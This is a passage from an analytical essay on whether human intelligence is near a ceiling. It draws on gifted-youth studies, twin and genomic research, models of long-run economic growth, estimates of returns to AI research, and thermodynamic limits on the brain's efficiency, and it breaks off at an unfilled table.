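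The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) makes better use of the human case in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization, because civilization began as soon as a species was able to start one, and biological evolution has had little time since. If so, human ability is near the minimum that civilization requires and has nothing to do with how high intelligence can go. But brains had been about their present size for hundreds of thousands of years before civilization began, which complicates the argument. Perhaps larger brains needed too much food or made childbirth too dangerous, neither of which would stop a machine. Or perhaps, as Cannell would say, extra neurons no longer helped much in an animal with only one lifetime of experience to learn from. We can't tell from skulls which explanation is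 right, because either would have kept brains the same size.

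## Differences in ability among people

Researchers can compare living people to see whether extra ability still helps, while skulls don't show whether it had stopped helping when brains stopped growing. People today share much the same culture and nearly the same brain design, yet they achieve very different things. If extra ability stops helping near the top of the human range, minds like ours may be close to a limit, but if it keeps helping, modest improvements to such minds could be very valuable. This evidence concerns only how much room for improvement remains, because unusually clever people still learn from others as everyone else does.

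### Einstein and von Neumann

One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* pointed out that Einstein had far greater scientific output than an average person without having more computing power, and asked why better software couldn't take an AI further in whatever direction Einstein's brain differed from the average.

Cannell answered that science is often a winner-takes-all race, in which a small lead in ability brings a huge lead in fame. Few people outside physics have heard of Hendrik Lorentz or Hermann Minkowski, who worked on the same problems as Einstein. Cannell also argued that the most intelligent people show the upper potential of the human brain, which "clearly asymptotes", or levels off towards a limit.

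A commenter imagined 1,000 scientists who are better than 96% of their colleagues, with 500 of them replaced by 100 scientists of Einstein's calibre. The commenter was 90% confident that the resulting group of 600 would achieve more than the original 1,000 in theoretical physics, and 60% confident for chemistry. For that to happen, each Einstein would have to be worth more than five of the scientists they replace. Cannell thought these guesses were about right, so he accepts that ability matters a great deal, but he thinks it has a limit. In his view John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science, was not ten times as good as Einstein. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so if ability had no limit, a few of them should have been ten or a hundred times as good as von Neumann, and Cannell sees no sign of them.

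However, if intelligence follows an ordinary bell curve, we wouldn't expect to find anyone far above von Neumann even if brains could be much better than his. A standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread, is 15 points on an IQ test. The cleverest of a billion people should be about 6.0 standard deviations above the average, and the cleverest of 100 billion about 6.7, a difference of only ten points or so. Most of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived also never learned to read, so the number who could have become scientists was far smaller.

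Output can also vary much more than ability does. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing research takes about eight separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would be about 26 times as productive, because the advantages multiply (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If he was right, Einstein's achievements didn't require a brain far better than other physicists' brains, as Cannell says. But a machine modestly better than a good scientist at every step would also produce many times as much.

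Cannell attributes some of the gap between programmers to practice, since the best ones often started early and concentrated for longer, advantages that build on each other. He also thinks people overrate von Neumann because of his extraordinary mental arithmetic, which would be less useful now that scientists have computers. The commenter found much of this plausible and agreed that genes alone probably didn't explain von Neumann. But the commenter suspected that if the order in which von Neumann learned things mattered, some software changes could produce minds like his more reliably.

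### The top 1%

Fame is a poor measure of ability, so it's better to choose people before they have achieved anything and see what becomes of them. The psychologist Julian Stanley began doing this at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. According to Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, most participants were 12 or 13 and had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. They then took the SAT, an American university entrance exam for students four or five years older.

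An ordinary school test can't separate very able children, because most of them get nearly everything right. The SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores. Few of the children had studied algebra, so they had to reason through questions that older students had learned to answer in class. The study recruited 2,188 children from roughly the top 1% of their age group, 778 from the top 1 in 200, and 501 from the top 1 in 10,000. Including two later groups, it has followed more than 5,000 people, many into middle age.

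Children who scored at least 500 out of 800 on either the mathematical or the verbal half of the test could learn a full high-school course in three weeks at a summer programme. Those who scored at least 700 could learn at least twice as much in the same time. Twenty years later, 30% of those who had scored at least 500 and 50% of those who had scored at least 700 had a doctorate (including medical and law degrees), compared with about 1% nationally.

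Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students with Intellectual Gifts*, divide 2,329 participants from the top 1% in ability into four equal groups by their combined SAT score at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had between 2.3 and 5 times the bottom quarter's odds of each of five outcomes: earning a doctorate, publishing scientific research, publishing literary work, holding a patent, and having an income in the top 5%. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. They argue that earlier studies appeared to find one because they used tests that were too easy or samples that were too small.

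This is good evidence that achievement keeps rising with ability even at the top, but the odds are a poor measure of how much more capable the top quarter was. Suppose achievement in the bottom quarter follows a bell curve, and getting a patent takes achievement two standard deviations above that group's average. About 2.3% of the group will get one. If the top quarter's average is only half a standard deviation higher, 6.7% will, which makes their odds three times as high. Modest differences in ability can therefore produce ratios like these, and so could returns to ability that are diminishing but still above zero.

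Opportunity might also explain part of the gap. A reviewer of an earlier paper suggested that teachers had seen the children's scores and given the top scorers extra help, which got them into better universities. Among 1,586 people, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that those with higher mathematics scores at 13 had more patents and scientific publications than others with the same level of degree. To test the reviewer's explanation, they separated the 240 who had attended one of the 15 best graduate schools from the 766 who had gone elsewhere, and found that higher scorers did better in both groups. This makes the reviewer's explanation less likely, but it can't rule out advantages from before the test, such as parents who taught their children mathematics at home.

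Comparing the top 1% with the top 1 in 10,000 gives some support to Cannell. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% for about four decades, and 4.1% of them had tenure (a permanent post) at a major research university. According to Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review, the figure was 7.5% among 320 somewhat younger people from the top 1 in 10,000, so a score a hundred times rarer went with less than twice the chance of tenure. But permanent posts are scarce, and many brilliant people don't want one. The difference looks larger among people who already hold such jobs. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports on 18 participants who were in tenured or tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at top-50 American universities. At 13 they had averaged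 697 in mathematics, almost exactly the cut-off for the top 1 in 10,000. The sample is small, but few of them seem to have been ordinary members of the top 1%.

The study also bears on whether intelligence is one quantity or many. Researchers tested the spatial ability of 563 participants, such as how well they could picture a shape after it is turned, and followed up when they were 48. By then, 160 had published academic work or obtained a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of work they had done, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. People with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, while people who published in the humanities tended to be stronger in verbal reasoning. These differences would not show up in a single score, so even among people near the top, the kind of ability matters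 as well as the level.

### Ability in the general population

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found that higher ability in youth went with better results on most measures of later education, work, health and social life. It used four studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, starting in 1957. The relation was usually close to a straight line, and any curve was nearly always too slight to matter in practice. This is evidence against the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. Clearer Thinking mostly found the same in separate data, although a score for being a good employee was an exception.

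Ability accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people on some measures and almost none on others. The samples represented whole populations, so only about five of the 48,558 people would have been in the top 1 in 10,000. The results are therefore strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120, but they can't show whether one exists at 160.

The way IQ scores are assigned also limits what we can conclude from a straight line. Test makers rank people by how many questions they get right, then assign scores so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. The scale has no true zero, so it doesn't mean that they are 30% cleverer than average. If test makers spaced the top scores more widely, the same data would show diminishing returns, and if they bunched them together, the data would show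 increasing returns. A straight line therefore shows that people with higher ranks continue to do better, but not how much extra ability each step up the ranking represents.

### Brain volume and test scores

Cannell thinks that enlarging an animal's brain soon stops helping if the animal has only one lifetime of experience to learn from. People's brains differ in size by chance, so comparing them provides a rough check on this claim. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, compared brain scans of 13,608 British adults with their scores on a two-minute reasoning test. After adjusting for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People with an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, or about two IQ points. Brain volume accounted for roughly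 2% of the variation in scores.

Earlier studies had found a stronger relation. The first to use brain scans, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. As researchers pooled more data, their estimates fell to 0.37, then 0.29, then 0.24. This may be partly because striking results are easier to publish. One review found an average of 0.30 in published studies and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Nave and colleagues avoided this problem by announcing their method in advance. Their short test was a crude measure, though, and correcting for that raises their figure to about 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used four tests and found 0.28.

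If the two points per 100 cubic centimetres held for an extra 1,500 cubic centimetres, about as much as a second brain, the gain would be 2.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average person into the top 2%. That would be useful but disappointing for a doubling of brain size, which fits what Cannell says about brain size. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, though, and Nave and colleagues found that the relation was weaker or absent among people with unusually large or small brains. They also couldn't tell whether larger brains cause higher scores, because people with larger brains may differ in other ways, such as schooling.

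The weak correlation between brain size and intelligence also supports Cannell's critics. Men have considerably larger brains than women but get almost the same intelligence test scores, and Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams at his death, somewhat less than the average man's. The difference between exceptional and ordinary minds is therefore mostly not due to size. Other possible explanations include how neurons connect, how well they work and what the person has learned, all of which are closer to software than to hardware. People therefore seem to vary widely in algorithmic efficiency, or how much ability they get from a given amount of computing.

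### Harmful mutations and common variants

Genes account for a good part of the variation in cognitive ability. Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2009) studied 11,000 pairs of twins in *A Twin Study of the Genetics of High Cognitive Ability* and attributed about half of the variation in who scores in the top 15% to genetic differences. Estimates for adults across the whole range of ability go as high as 80%. These figures describe particular populations in their actual circumstances and would change if schooling became more or less equal.

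Cannell argues that evolution keeps producing harmful mutations and removes them only slowly. If people differ in intelligence mainly because of how many they carry, the most intelligent people have the fewest, and their ability is roughly what a human brain can achieve without many harmful mutations. A commenter replied that mutations do have a sizeable effect, but that genetic studies had refuted them as the main explanation. In this view, intelligence, like height, depends mostly on many common variants that each raise or lower it slightly. Nobody has inherited more than a fraction of the helpful variants, so a person far more intelligent than anyone who has lived is at least conceivable.

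To see how much room this leaves, suppose that 10,000 common variants each add the same small amount to intelligence, and that everyone has an even chance of carrying each one. The average person would carry 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Among eight billion people, the highest count would be about 5,315. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average.

Even if harmful mutations explain why people differ in intelligence, the most intelligent people may still be far from the limit. If the average person carried 25 mutations that affected intelligence, the luckiest people alive would have one or none, and Cannell would be right that they were almost as good as the design allows. But if the average were 400, the luckiest person alive would still carry about 280. That person would be about six standard deviations above average, while a person with none would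 be 20 above. Cannell's argument therefore holds only if the important mutations are few and fairly large in effect, as well as harmful.

Evidence since the 2000s suggests that both rare and common genetic variants affect intelligence. In *Genomic Analysis of Family Data Reveals Additional Genetic Effects on Intelligence and Personality*, David Hill and colleagues (2018) studied about 20,000 people in Scotland. They estimated that variants which standard genetic surveys capture poorly, many of them rare, explain over half of the genetic differences in intelligence. This is roughly what Cannell would expect, since natural selection tends to keep harmful mutations rare. However, in *Estimation and Mapping of the Missing Heritability of Human Phenotypes*, Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) examined the full genomes of 347,630 people and found a larger role for common variants. Averaged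 over 34 traits and diseases, common variants accounted for 68% of the heritability that family studies find, and rare ones for 20%. That average may not hold for intelligence. But geneticists have linked hundreds of regions of the genome to intelligence, nearly all with tiny effects, and because so many regions each contribute a little, even the most intelligent people are probably not close to a genetic limit.

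Another commenter on Cannell's post suggested two other reasons why helpful variants might not have spread to everyone. Some may be new, and others may have physical drawbacks that a computer might not share.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They considered parents who create several embryos through IVF, test the embryos' genes and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among such embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Choosing the best of a hundred would gain 18.8 points, and the best of a thousand 24.3.

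These gains shrink because each choice is limited to what two parents can pass on. Shulman and Bostrom also considered turning stem cells from the chosen embryo into new eggs and sperm, so that many generations of selection could take place in a laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten for ten generations could add as many as 130 IQ points. From an average of 100, a gain that large would put a person more than eight standard deviations above the average, higher than any of the people who have ever lived would be likely to reach by chance.

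The estimate depends on predicting the genetic part of IQ almost perfectly, which nobody can do. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated that choosing embryos by the genetic scores then available would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points. Repeated selection also requires that the effects of different variants keep adding up, even in combinations that no living person has. Breeders have found that this can hold for surprisingly long. Researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, when the average was under 5%. After about a hundred generations it was over 20%, far higher than in any plant they started with.

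But oil content is a much simpler trait than intelligence, and extreme selection often damages other traits. Breeders have made meat chickens grow several times as fast as in the 1950s, and many go lame or die of heart failure. A brain with thousands of extra helpful variants might have similar problems, or some of the variants might be redundant. Nobody has tested a mind outside the human range, so the genetic evidence makes much cleverer people plausible but doesn't show how much more they could achieve.

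## Economic growth, research productivity and forecasts

Economic history shows how much ordinary human minds have accelerated growth, but not what a much cleverer mind would achieve. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which, as David Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy, would have been unthinkable in the Middle Ages. The cultural transition may be the only change of its kind if a single rule explains every acceleration since people began to accumulate culture. But if farming or industry changed the rule, a similar change has happened again without any improvement in the brain.

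### One curve or several modes

The case for a single rule comes from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He combined two assumptions. More people have more ideas, and since everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. And before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer ones, because populations grew until food ran short. Together they give

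growth rate of population = *k* × population

where *k* is a constant. Under this rule each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 2,000 years, the next takes 1,000 and the one after that 500, so the population would become infinite after 4,000 years. Growth speeds up enormously although the rule never changes.

The record follows this pattern loosely. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses population figures from Kremer, in which the world grew from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC, a rate at which doubling takes more than 15,000 years. Between 2000 and 1000 BC the population grew from 27 to 50 million, a rate at which doubling takes about 1,100 years. But between AD 200 and 600 it grew only from 190 to 200 million, about five times slower than in the second millennium BC, even though several times as many people were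 alive to have ideas.

Kremer also compared societies that could not exchange technology. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth, as we would also expect from Henrich's model of skills in isolated groups.

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history differently. He thinks the economy usually grows at a steady rate, and that on rare occasions a faster way of growing appears, starts small and eventually takes over. He fitted a combination of three such modes to estimates of world output over two million years. A draft from May 2000 by Hanson gives these figures:

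| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The last row gives a doubling time of six years, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's formula treats the change to industry as slow and still under way around 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. Output then took 19 years to double after 2000, which suggests that growth is not heading towards the rate in the table.

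The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson also included an earlier stage, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The foraging economy grew about 150 times as fast as those brains. This is a difficulty for the ceiling view, because if we judge transitions by how much they speed up growth, the arrival of humans was no more remarkable than the arrival of farms or factories. However, Hanson acknowledges that brain size and economic output aren't directly comparable, and the similarity of the three ratios could easily be a coincidence.

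If another growth mode arrived and were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double in about two weeks. A later version of Hanson's paper gave a doubling time of days. His method does little to predict when this would happen. When he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode, he got dates of 1976 and 1996, which had both already passed.

### The state of the ancient data

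Hanson's growth rate for foraging follows from two population estimates. Geneticists estimate that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago, and perhaps 4 million were alive in 10,000 BC. That is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years. The series has only one figure in between, so the population could have crashed and recovered many times without the series showing it. There are also no records of ancient output, so Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence.

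Later figures are better but still too rough for this argument. Jones's series has 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, so the growth rate seems to have fallen by nearly two thirds after AD 1, but if the true figure for AD 1 was 115 million, the rate didn't fall.

Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* and rejected Kremer's claim that growth was proportional to population. He thought that growth before industry was probably too messy for either smooth curve, though it may have had a rough upper limit in each era. In a long reply, Roodman pointed out that growth needn't be proportional to size in order to accelerate. His own rule is

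growth rate = *s* × (size of the economy)^*B*

where *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is steady, and if it is 1, the result is Kremer's rule. Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, and any value above 0 leads to infinite output in a finite time if nothing interferes.

Roodman also tested whether the apparent jumps might be random noise around a single curve. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and found that it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820. That is weak evidence for separate episodes, and he accepted that growth may well have come in bursts. He gave significant weight to the possibility that the bursts are all over. But he noted that bursts don't rule out explosive growth, since Hanson's series of growth modes also explodes if continued a few steps further.

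### What the two sides make of it

Defenders of the ceiling view see farming and industry as examples of successful cultural accumulation. Farming fed more people, and printing and science helped them share more of what they knew, so both *N* and *s* in Cannell's relation rose. Jones supports this reading with a single growth model that produces both thousands of years of nearly constant living standards and the sudden rise of the last two centuries.

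People who expect further gains can answer that gains depend on how knowledge spreads, and that this has changed before. Hanson noticed that in 1750 the whole economy took about a century to double, while the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. He tentatively suggested that industry grew out of a new way of passing on knowledge. Farmers had mostly picked up seeds and tools from their neighbours, whereas scientists learned from other specialists wherever they lived.

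Both descriptions fit, and better population figures wouldn't decide between them. Each of Hanson's modes has the same mathematical form with a different constant, so his account doesn't establish a change in kind even if it is right. Kremer's account doesn't rule out much faster growth either. His rule stopped working when richer people began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people with ideas. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that machines able to replace human labour might remove this limit. A company can spend its profits on more AI systems to do research, and put them to work as soon as it has the chips. The old rule might then apply again, with output doubling in months instead of centuries, without contradicting the ceiling view.

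### Falling research productivity

People have long used technology to improve technology. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use its latest chips to design better ones. Yet Intel never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and its growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can, because even if a million times as many people or machines were improving software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon limit their progress.

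Such loops don't run away partly because research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of various technologies with the research effort that went into them. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their result for computer chips. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, in line with Moore's law, but the same percentage improvement took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

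He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first. The comparison could mean either that few ideas remain or that the remaining ones are harder to reach. Human researchers have had roughly the same brains throughout, so we can't tell from the figures whether a more capable mind would also find the remaining ideas hard.

Self-improvement could also continue even as research productivity falls. In 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in transistor count. If better chips had translated directly into more research, the extra research would have far outweighed the growing difficulty. They didn't because people still had to do most of the work, a limit that wouldn't apply to an AI system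 that could do all of it.

### The returns parameter

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse that situation in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems have taken over all research on AI software and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much intellectual work, either because each AI researcher needs half the computing or because it has become correspondingly more capable. Everything then depends on

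*r* = doublings of software ÷ doublings of total research effort so far

If *r* is 1, each software doubling takes twice as much research as the last. The previous doubling also left twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes the same time. More generally, the research needed for a doubling is 2^(1/*r*) times what the last one needed, and there are twice as many researchers to do it:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

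With an *r* of 0.7 this ratio is about 1.35, so progress slows down. With an *r* of 3 it is about 0.63, so progress accelerates. Starting from a doubling that takes a month, the times in days are:

| Software doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| Total for all five | 300 | 73 |

Even in the slow case, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson think may be comparable to the present yearly rate for the best AI systems. In the fast case, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take about 80 days. The formula gives infinitely many doublings soon after that, so it must stop applying at some point. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* has to fall to zero at the physical limits.

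To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson mostly use work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's central estimate was 1.4 for software that recognises images, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson adjust for improvements that these figures don't include, such as new abilities, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4.

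But researchers made all those gains while their computers were getting faster, which let them run more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed. This range includes both outcomes, so their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is about as strong as the evidence supports. Training each new system can also take months, though they expect more efficient methods to shorten this.

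The value of *r* measures how fast software would improve, but not how far it could go. Eth and Davidson assume there is plenty of room above the human level, for much the same reason as Bostrom. Their unit also doesn't distinguish a new kind of intelligence from more of the existing kind. It converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, so a new kind would appear only as a large number of doublings. Even a very high *r* could therefore mean a huge number of AI systems, each no more insightful than a good human scientist, which Cannell could accept.

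### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which is a stronger claim than Eth and Davidson's conclusion. It requires growth to stay exponential or faster through many doublings, and he thinks a claim this unusual needs unusually good evidence. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

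Thorstad uses world population to show how badly such curves can mislead. In 1960, a well-known paper fitted an accelerating curve to past population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but people then began having fewer children, and demographers now expect the population to level off near 11 billion.

This is a good reason not to trust any growth formula over dozens of doublings, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop soon after AI reaches the human level, because a trend can break late as well as early. The point about ideas getting harder to find is also weaker against Eth and Davidson, who include it in *r*. And further large gains needn't be sudden. Thorstad calculates that something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers that too slow for an intelligence explosion, but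 it would be more than enough for the further-gains view, provided that what doubles is intelligence.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, so economists can try to measure the loop directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

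- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises for each 1% of extra research effort. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1.
- A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the index.
- Each extra point on the index raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured properly.

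Suppose each point adds 15% to research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by about 1% and produces another 1% gain in efficiency. So 15% is the threshold at which the loop just sustains itself.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is an increase of about 9% per point, so a 1% gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, and a system that could take over a whole research project might raise it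 sharply.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement counts. Using that figure in their formula, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. An adjustment in the other direction is equally defensible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for the testing organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

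A feedback loop could also be strong without producing broad gains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only narrow ability. AI systems might keep getting better at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data.

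Even within AI research, AI that helps with only some tasks may speed up progress only briefly. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the total still falls by only about half. Further progress then has to wait until somebody improves the other process. A narrow acceleration like this would be poor evidence for the further-gains view, which predicts gains that are broad as well as large.

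### What forecasters assume about progress past the human level

Most forecasts concern speed or automation, and someone who holds the ceiling view could agree with any of the estimates below. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

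AI Impacts surveys machine learning researchers on a question closer to the disputed one. It asks them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then asks how likely it is that machines will soon be vastly better than humans at all professions. In the 2022 survey, the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So most respondents expected large further gains eventually but doubted that they would follow at once. But "vastly better" could mean much faster or much more insightful, and only the second would count against Cannell's view. The respondents also had no more evidence than anyone else about minds beyond the human range.

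The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025, simulates the period after AI takes over coding and then research. It defines a system as superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over an ordinary professional at nearly every intellectual task. To reach that level, the model extrapolates the improvement in AI systems' research judgement past the best human researchers. This may be reasonable, since people keep achieving more as their ability rises, right up to the top of the human range. But its estimate of when superintelligence would arrive holds only if ability continues to rise beyond that range, which Cannell disputes by claiming that human ability levels off near von Neumann's level.

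## Physical and algorithmic limits on intelligence per unit of computing

Cannell's belief that human ability levels off rests partly on an argument from engineering. Designers of a new technology can often improve everything about it at once. Later, improving one property makes another worse, as when a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. Engineers call the set of best available compromises the Pareto frontier. Programmers reached it long ago on old Atari games consoles, and even the most skilled could not make one run a modern game. In an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that brains are close to this frontier in energy, size and speed.

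If he is right, a machine far more capable than a brain needs far more hardware and energy, and AI will reach the human level only when ordinary chips have little room left to improve. If brains were a million times less efficient than a practical computer could be, chips could keep improving at their usual rate for perhaps two decades after matching them. An AI that designed its own chips might make those gains much sooner.

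### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Before the erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total disorder fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses, in the form of heat. The least possible heat is

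*k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, 310 degrees on that scale, it comes to 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists usually give such small energies in electronvolts (eV) of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which makes the limit about 0.0185 eV.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A synapse is a junction between two neurons, and each operation is roughly a multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review, puts the brain's power at 10 to 20 watts, but a factor of two hardly matters here. The energy for each operation is

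10 joules a second ÷ 10¹⁴ operations a second = 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 eV

The brain uses about 620,000 eV per operation, which is 34 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A brain a million times more efficient would use 0.62 eV per operation, enough to erase 34 bits at that limit. Cannell rounds the 0.62 eV to 1 eV.

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He attributed this to the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. He thought evolution can do much better because the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel may be close to 100% efficient. But that enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old, while general intelligence is very recent.

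Cannell replied that no practical computer could do a synapse's work for 1 eV. A switch that uses 0.02 eV gives the wrong result almost half the time because heat randomly disturbs it. At 0.1 eV it fails about once in a hundred times, and a dependable circuit needs around 1 eV per bit. A synapse also handles graded signals, which it represents as the number of charged particles that cross it. Small counts fluctuate too much to be precise, so matching an eight-bit digital multiplication, which distinguishes 256 levels, takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 eV each.

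Cannell also counts the wiring, treating each nanometre of wire as a tiny switch that needs the minimum energy again. His figures imply about a million kilometres of nerve fibre in the brain, using 0.1 to 1 watt, and he estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. On this account the brain would need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, so at 10 watts it uses 5 to 50 times that minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of the argument. A reliable bit does need more energy to hold it in place, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Physics also doesn't require a machine to multiply using large numbers of charged particles.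 An eight-bit digital multiplication has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 eV.

The size of the brain's inefficiency depends almost entirely on which of these assumptions we accept:

| Assumed minimum for one synaptic operation | Energy | Brain's use compared with it |
|---|---|---|
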